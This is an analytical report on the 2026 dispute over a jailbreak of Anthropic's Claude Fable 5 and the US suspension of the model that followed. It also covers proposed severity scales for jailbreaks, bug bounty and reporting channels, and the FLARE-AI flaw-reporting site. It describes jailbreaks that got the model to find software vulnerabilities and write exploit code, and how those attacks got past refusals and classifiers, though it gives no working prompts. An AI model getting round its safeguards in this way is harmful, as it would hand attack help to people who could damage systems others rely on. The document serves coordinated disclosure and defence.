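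Amazon may not have been the only company to complain. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five others called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that these five had also found a way around the safeguards. Neither outlet named them. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

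White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. Bessent met with the White House chief of staff and other senior officials on Friday morning to decide what to do.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time that Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials on three calls. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the formal directive came at 5:21 pm. The developer Simon Willison ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop responding, and he lost access at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

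The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

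### What Anthropic had in writing

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, Anthropic complained that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The letter contained no details. But Anthropic also said it had already reviewed a written report, which it believed was the basis for the directive.

These two claims are compatible if the report came from Amazon. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability disclosure specialist who later commented on Gold Eagle, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's warning to the government came after the report. Anthropic therefore had written evidence by 12 June at the latest, and probably earlier. No public account gives a date for any written evidence from the government.

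Anthropic had to work out which report the government meant while the government was telling it to withdraw the product, and it could only say that it "believed" it had the right one. A case number would have removed the doubt. When CERT/CC dealt with seven AI companies in 2025, each company could open the same numbered case and read the same report.

### Two versions of Friday afternoon

| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
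|---|---|---|
| Did the government ask for cooperation first? | Yes, officials spent hours "begging" for it | No, they set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
| Did Amodei refuse to fix the flaw? | Yes | No, the company asked what the threat was so that it could fix it |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour the president's June order on AI | The government tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved it |
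| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Yes, in part | The White House never raised it |

The claim that Amodei refused comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who based it on conversations with people inside and outside the government. According to Politico, Amodei asked for more time and information, argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to be dangerous, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. This may explain the disagreement, since officials who already thought they had proof could well have heard a refusal, even if Anthropic meant to fix the flaw once it understood it. Ninety minutes left little time to clarify what Anthropic intended.

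The claim about China is weaker because it comes from one unnamed person, who spoke to Semafor for *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The suspicion was that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear which group, how it had done so, or how the White House knew.

Anthropic's relations with the government were also bad before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and added about 50 more after officials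 approved it. Gizmodo cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the directive. But if the Post is right, the jailbreak report gave officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted, and the same report about a company on better terms with the government might have led only to a few phone calls.

### How serious was it?

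Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

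Moussouris agreed. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She argued that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need every day, and that Anthropic couldn't remove it without making the model worse at defence. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, but she has worked on vulnerability disclosure for decades and advises the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

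Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the same jailbreak could have produced. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known bugs and new code in which they had planted bugs. A weak model and a strong one may both find every bug in easy code, so the test can't show how much of the stronger model's extra ability the jailbreak would unlock on harder code. To find out, someone would have to try the jailbreak on code with difficult, unknown bugs and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and a weaker model. Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a comparison.

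The government released no technical evidence for its view when it imposed the controls. Officials relied on the NSA's check and on the source, whom Sacks called a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. Much of their case concerned Anthropic's behaviour. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A senior official told Politico that colleagues were baffled because Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb and then declined to switch it off over a known flaw.

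That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's public position, but it doesn't show that the flaw was dangerous, because a company can respond badly to a trivial report. If the jailbreak really did give access to Mythos's full capabilities, it was dangerous however well Anthropic responded.

The government's AI testers, at the body then called CAISI, seem to have been more impressed with the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month. Safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one technique, so CAISI's reported view doesn't directly contradict the NSA's.

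#### The open letter

On 14 June a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos asked the government to lift the controls. Axios' *AI+* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by that evening, and the number later passed 100, according to SC Media. The signatories included Moussouris, security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and Chris Wysopal, who in 2002 helped write one of the first coordinated disclosure guidelines.

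The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that the controls took the best tools away from defenders without hindering attackers. It also asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper when they signed the letter, so it adds little to what she had reported about the jailbreak. It is still good evidence that experienced defenders value these models and distrusted how the government had acted. The letter also doesn't quite match the position of Anthropic, which says that the underlying model is better than any other at this work and that Fable 5 was safe because the safeguards blocked access to the most dangerous abilities.

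### A claim made in public

Around the same time, a researcher known as Pliny claimed on social media to have jailbroken Fable 5. There was no embargo, so Anthropic, the government and criminals could all read the posts as soon as they went up.

According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic responded that some of the answers Pliny posted hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information already available elsewhere. The company found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to obtain dangerous material. VPN Central explains that persuading a model to drop a refusal is different from defeating the separate classifiers that block high-risk requests.

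The posts may still have influenced the government. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that officials were alarmed by claims from Amazon and from "another cybersecurity researcher", who may well have been Pliny.

Publishing without notice would have been reckless if the jailbreak had produced working attack tools, because Anthropic would have had no time to block it. But publication let others examine the evidence and Anthropic's objections. Amazon reported its finding to Anthropic privately, as coordinated disclosure recommends, and the public had almost nothing to examine even though the consequences were far greater.

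### The new classifier

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor but fixed it anyway. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier was ready within 18 days of the directive.

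The figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it had tested or how well the classifier handles variations. OpenAI's experience with its 2023 filter suggests that variations matter.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, but even a small error rate could affect many people, because so few users are attackers. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests use the technique. A classifier that catches 99 of them but wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless requests would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops.

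When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the classifier therefore prevents very little harm. The classifier makes more sense if the government was right and the technique could have drawn on abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

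Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders, and pointed out that software bugs don't disappear when a model refuses more requests to look for them.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

After the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised designated government agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside the agencies' testers. The company also promised computing power for government testing and research.

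Anthropic's most important promise for disclosure is that when someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse after a model's release, it will quickly investigate and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also share any new safeguards so that the government can test them independently. For the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch its main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

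This promise goes further than the reporting laws in California and New York, which would not normally cover a jailbreak that nobody had misused. But it is voluntary, and its scope depends on the word "significant". Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, so the promise, read literally, might not have required the company to report it. Anthropic also set no deadline in hours or days and did not say which agency would receive the reports. It did promise to take part in Gold Eagle, but that covers only ordinary software bugs.

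### Where coordinated disclosure broke down

Like the clinic researcher, Amazon told the vendor first. But the researcher then gave the vendor 90 days, while Jassy told the White House within two days of the model's release. That was hardly enough time for Anthropic to finish investigating, let alone train a new classifier.

Telling a government early can be reasonable, since a finder may want help if a flaw could affect banks or hospitals. Amazon also had its own reasons to worry, because its many cloud customers are obvious targets. Its interests were unusually mixed. Its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a reason not to damage the company, but it also develops its own AI models. The problem was that the government worked on the report separately from the vendor. According to the Anthropic side, the company first heard that officials saw a national security threat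 when they told it to take the models down.

Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for this kind of report, since both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. It isn't known whether Amazon used it. The channel connects companies to each other and has no published procedure for involving a government.

When the government became involved, there was no agreed way to decide how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote that developers had no common standard for which findings to deal with first and governments had none for when to act. After the suspension, it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS proposed that the government judge jailbreaks partly by how widely they work, how dangerous the resulting answers are and how many people could obtain the technique. Amazon's finding looks fairly mild in breadth and availability, because the technique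 was reportedly narrow and the paper was private. Officials and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how dangerous the answers were, and a scale wouldn't have settled that without a test both sides trusted.

No neutral party was available to run a test. Anthropic had tested its own product, Moussouris was reviewing the paper at Anthropic's request, and the NSA was advising the officials who had to decide (and, if the Post is right, had already been lobbying for controls). CAISI was the obvious candidate because it already tested models for both the government and the companies, but its researchers are first reported as joining the discussions on 15 June, at a Commerce Department meeting three days after the directive. In the first of CERT/CC's two jailbreak cases in 2025, by contrast, its staff reproduced the jailbreak themselves before publishing anything.

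CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for such reports. The two agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and variations on it, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and decide what could safely be made public. Testing other models would have been particularly useful in this case, because Anthropic's main defence was that its competitors' models could do the same thing. The NSA is an odd choice to judge these reports if it is also pressing for a particular outcome, so the process would be more convincing if CAISI or an outside body did the testing and published at least a summary.

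Finally, Anthropic didn't get a realistic amount of time to fix the flaw. It needed up to 18 days to build and test its classifier, and officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Nobody has published evidence that attackers were using this technique, and the government doesn't seem to have looked for any option between leaving the model alone and taking it down. The argument for such a short deadline is that if anyone could use Fable 5 to mount attacks that only Mythos made possible, leaving it running for even a week might have been dangerous.

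Anthropic might have been able to compromise by sending all coding and security work to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks while it trained the new classifier, since Fable 5 could already hand blocked requests to that model. Customers would have kept Fable 5 for everything else. This would still have annoyed many of them, but much less than losing it altogether.

The case may also affect how companies handle future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. Researchers, too, may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw if they want it fixed but don't want hundreds of millions of people to lose the tool.

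## A severity scale for jailbreaks and an open reporting channel

In early July 2026, as Claude Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. It had started developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners after the dispute over Amazon's report, when Anthropic and the US government couldn't agree on whether one jailbreak mattered. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Reporters don't have to sign an NDA.

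Developers can't expect to get rid of every jailbreak, so they need a way to rank them and decide which to deal with first. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

### Four scores

Anthropic calls its proposal the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

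| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models already give the same help | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
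| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

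Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. For capability gain, the assessor considers whether the model's answers would help an expert or only a novice. A jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization if it took a specialist a week of careful prompting but then produced attacks that few human experts could write.

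Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 40 possible flaws in a bank's software and only two are real. An expert could pick out those two, but a novice probably couldn't, so the attacker still needs much of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

### From scores to a level

The assessor adds up the four scores and uses the total to assign one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were three times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

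*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) from a common tutorial is rated CJS-0.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0. Without this rule, some harmless jailbreaks would look alarming. For example, a popular prompt might get a model to repeat what tutorials already teach about a dozen kinds of attack. The prompt is public, works the first time and covers many tasks, so it would score high on three axes. But blocking it would protect nobody, because an attacker could read the tutorials instead.

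The rule also means that a small disagreement about capability gain can produce a large disagreement about severity. If the assessor scores the gain above zero because the prompt saves an attacker even a little time, the other three scores count in full and the level could jump. In Amazon's case, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which would make the jailbreak informational. Officials who believed the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities would presumably have scored the capability gain near the top.

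An assessor who thinks the total understates the danger may raise the level, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- A particular answer is dangerous enough to need a response, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. A new critical flaw in widely used software would qualify.
- The developer can't block the jailbreak soon, because it exploits something fundamental about the model.
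- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed problems to create a much greater risk.

The exception for dangerous answers fixes an obvious weakness in the scoring. A technique that finds only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, even if half the world's servers have that vulnerability.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on timing. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software for logging program events, became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's example, if a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model did exactly the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already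 detects the flaw.

A CJS rating is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. A jailbreak that rates CJS-3 in September could rate CJS-0 in December if another company has since released a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks. A reader who sees only the September rating would then overestimate the flaw's urgency, and one who sees only the December rating might wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

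The choice of baseline can also be contentious. Suppose one jailbreak works on two companies' models. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as a tool attackers already have, both can rate the jailbreak's capability gain as zero, and neither has to treat it as urgent. A sensible baseline would include a rival's model only with its safeguards working.

### How publication raises the score

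A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on whether the finder publishes it. A hard-to-find technique can score 0 while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Once the reporter publishes it, it gets the full score, which may raise the total enough to reach the next severity level. By contrast, publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw doesn't change its CVSS base score.

It makes sense for the rating to rise when a jailbreak becomes public, since more attackers can then use it. But this gives researchers a reason to break an embargo. If a researcher tells only the company, the rating stays low, and a busy company may handle her report after a less dangerous jailbreak that someone has posted on social media. A company could also use the scale to defend a permanent NDA by arguing that secrecy makes the flaw less severe.

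One remedy would be to record two ratings, the current one and the one the jailbreak would have after publication. If a jailbreak is CJS-2 while confidential but would be CJS-3 once published, and the embargo ends on 30 November, the company should plan to have a CJS-3 repair ready by then. Anthropic's draft does not include a second rating.

Discoverability can also rise without any publication, as methods of finding jailbreaks improve. CNAS recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic reported that red teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours testing its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, Britain's AISI developed a stronger automated attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so the figures don't measure how much easier the work had become. But many more people could now be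 able to find a jailbreak that once took specialists months, so a rating from January might be out of date.

### The CNAS alternative

On 26 June, shortly before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes for the government to use. Three of them overlap with Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | Range, from least to most serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for one prompt, for many in one field, or for many across several fields | Breadth |
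| Depth | Works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Gives help that is minor or already available, up to help with severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | Available to one sophisticated team, up to anyone who can copy a public prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

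Depth is a useful addition. A jailbreak that lasts for one answer might produce a fragment of attack code, while one that lasts through hours of work could let an agent break into a network by itself. AISI extended its Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to agent tasks, which would clearly raise its rating under the CNAS scheme. A CJS assessor would have to account for the change under another axis, most likely capability gain.

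CNAS links the overall judgement to a range of responses but gives no formula for combining the axes. The government might ask for a patch to one jailbreak or broader changes to the safeguards. For greater risks, access could be limited to people who have verified their identity or closed to the public entirely. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful if a jailbreak had already spread too widely to contain.

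The proposals also differ in who receives a report. Anthropic wants researchers to send jailbreaks to the developer, and its scale would help the developer explain them to the government. The CNAS plan would send reports to the government's AI testers and the NSA. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead, so officials would have recent evidence when a report arrived.

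Government testing would make the rating less dependent on the vendor, but the finder could lose control over publication. CNAS would have the agencies authorise disclosure but sets no deadline, so they could extend an embargo indefinitely. A researcher outside the United States might also hesitate to give an unpatched attack to an American intelligence agency.

### Can a vendor grade itself?

Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI companies to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring systems, and expects it to face the same doubts about credibility. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint, although it agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most. Anthropic also wants its wider arrangements for testing models and sharing information with the government to become common rules for all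 frontier developers, according to @IT's *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026).

A vendor could get a low rating without lying by comparing its model with weaker ones only on code with easy bugs and reporting a capability gain of zero. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the vendor has chosen the four scores.

Still, outsiders can check more of the work than this objection suggests. Anyone can pay to use most rival models, so a researcher with the same test material could repeat the vendor's comparison. Testing what the vendor's own model could do on difficult problems without its safeguards is much harder, because it normally requires special access. Companies have already given such access to AISI and its American counterpart. Those testers could score capability gain before a dispute starts, using problems the vendor didn't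 choose.

Independent groups can also measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes testing four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such tests would make it easier to judge whether a vendor had underestimated the ease of weaponization.

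An older scale mostly avoids the baseline problem by counting. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started, gives its formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × danger of the outputs)

Suppose a jailbreak works on half the subjects tested and its outputs are rated 0.5 for danger. It scores 7.0 if it affects every vendor and model tested, but 3.8 if it affects only one vendor in five and one model in five. An outsider with access to the models can repeat most of this calculation, though someone still has to judge how dangerous the outputs are.

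The 0DIN score rises when more companies' models share a flaw. A CJS rating may fall if rival models already give the same help, because the attacker gains less. The 0DIN score is therefore more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and the CJS rating for judging how much one company's repair would achieve.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral organisation to run the jailbreak scale, ideally OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. The newsletter's author acknowledges that he helped found that project, and its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A neutral organisation would stop one company from writing the rules alone, but the vendor could still take the measurements itself.

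In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but point out that a jailbreak one developer treats as top severity might barely interest another. Ideally, they would require a company that overruled an independent expert's rating to get its leadership's approval and count the decision in published statistics, so the public could see if it regularly downgraded reports.

#### What the scale leaves out

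The scale would still have some gaps even if a neutral assessor applied it. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CJS rates the technique without considering where a business has installed the model, so each business would have to make that adjustment itself, which many never did with CVSS.

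None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, though an assessor could raise the level for that reason. In software security, CISA recently stopped tying federal agencies' repair deadlines to CVSS scores and adopted a method that also factors in actual exploitation.

### The HackerOne programme

The programme has much looser terms than Anthropic's NDA-bound biology bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

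Accounts differ on whether the programme pays researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it uncompensated. The Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso calls it a bug bounty in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, published on El lado del mal, and describes HackerOne as a platform where researchers receive rewards. But he gives no amounts and seems to be describing HackerOne in general, so the programme is probably unpaid.

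Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks in biology but gives only credit for similar jailbreaks in cyber. Giving only credit seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier warning, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. But a company that offers no money has less leverage to demand silence, and an unpaid channel attracts fewer people hoping to be paid for trivial variations.

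#### What counts as a finding

Before reporting a jailbreak, a researcher needs to know what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware, malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic wants to block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic intends to block it until it has a better way to limit access to people it can trust.
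- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing malware. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic classes vulnerability finding as high-risk dual use if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws, and as low-risk dual use if they can. A researcher who gets Fable 5 to find a bug therefore can't tell how serious her jailbreak is until she has tested other models on the same code. If she includes those results in her report, Anthropic gets a baseline measured outside the company.

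#### Warning other companies

Researchers can warn other vendors without the legal obstacle that remains under the biology NDA. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* takes the same approach to ordinary security bugs and asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. The finder still has to do all the correspondence. A researcher whose cyber jailbreak works on both Fable 5 and ChatGPT may tell OpenAI about it, but none of OpenAI's bounties covers such a jailbreak, so she may struggle to find anyone there whose job is to respond.

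#### The biology form

The public can report biology jailbreaks to Anthropic through a channel that is older than the cyber programme. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), dated 16 March, links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak. Their request that Anthropic extend the cyber programme's terms to CBRN is better justified, since a researcher also needs to know when she may publish and whom else she may tell.

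Anthropic has not published how many reports the cyber programme has received, how it rated them, or how long repairs took.

### From Anthropic's draft to a shared framework

Anthropic's page still describes the CJS scale as an early draft, but a closely related version now has wider backing. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These correspond closely to Anthropic's axes, and the four companies named in the CJS work all belong to the Forum, so the framework is probably a successor to the July draft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the framework to CVSS.

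The Forum's involvement also brings in OpenAI and Meta, neither of which Anthropic named as a partner on its draft. But publishing the framework doesn't oblige members to use it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published a rating for a newly reported jailbreak, so outsiders can't tell whether two companies would give the same jailbreak the same score.

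The government's position is less clear. In June the White House and Anthropic began work on shared criteria for judging jailbreaks, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, which relayed a Politico report. The criteria were to cover how deeply a jailbreak compromised the safeguards, what it exposed and its practical consequences. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests would help establish capability gain, but they don't determine how officials should respond to a particular jailbreak. There is no public sign that any agency has agreed to use the CJS scale or the Forum's framework, so officials could still treat a jailbreak as a national security emergency even if a company rates its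 severity as low.

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, and nobody has released an equivalent for biology, where the baseline would be harder to measure. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether another model can find a software bug by running it on the same code, but showing that a model helps a novice grow a pathogen may take a controlled study with human participants.

Zero capability gain would also mean something different in biology. Log4Shell rates zero today partly because defenders can now detect it as easily as attackers can. If five companies' models already gave out good instructions for making a biological weapon, a jailbreak that made a sixth company's model do the same would add little and score close to zero. But the instructions would be just as dangerous, and no scanner or patch would protect the people at risk. A biology scale would probably need to rate the danger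 of the answer as well as what it adds to existing tools.

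## FLARE-AI and the case for a common clearinghouse

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks lets a researcher warn other companies, but she has to contact each of them herself. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free website launched in July 2026, is meant to spare her most of that work. She fills in one form and chooses which companies and public bodies should get the report. At launch, the site could deliver it to only a few of them.

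Even a finished version of FLARE-AI would do little more than pass reports on. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who criticised the NDAs in the private bounties, want an independent clearinghouse that would also judge how serious each jailbreak is, set an embargo and pay the finder.

### The proposal behind it

FLARE-AI grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, described the situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that many researchers reported nothing, and others told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

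Under the proposal, every report would follow one template. The researcher would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw was in a model's answers, she would also state how often the bad answers appear, which is the kind of evidence the DEF CON judges kept requesting.

They also asked developers to replace the usual email address with a reporting programme that would cover safety problems as well as security bugs. Researchers could stay anonymous and still discuss the repair with the company, and the developer would promise a safe harbor.

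A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from suppliers of training data to app makers. A researcher would struggle to reach all of them without help, because companies often build a model into a product without the public knowing. The center would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it.

FLARE-AI provides a template and some of the routing. It can't make a company set up a programme, and it doesn't set embargoes.

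### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before designing the site, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents.

| Feature | Systems that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The reporter can stay anonymous | 3 |
| The organisation has a process for sharing reports with others | 8 |
| There is a route to making the flaw public | 9 |
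| The form has guidance on sexual images of children | 1 |

Eight of the 12 forms belong to organisations that have a process for sharing reports, but this count doesn't measure how often they use it. Three of the eight belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

The forms also range in length from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE. A researcher reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026).

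Many of the forms still leave out details that developers need. Most have a field for the model's name but not for its version, or for whether the reporter used the company's website or another firm's product. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms cover whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Organisations that receive reports said this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

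### Short forms or useful ones

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would put researchers off. People who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team.

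As a compromise, the form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. The team made contact details optional and added an "unknown" option for reporters who can't tell which model they were using. It also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. This is a sensible precaution, since many companies' terms forbid the testing that finds flaws.

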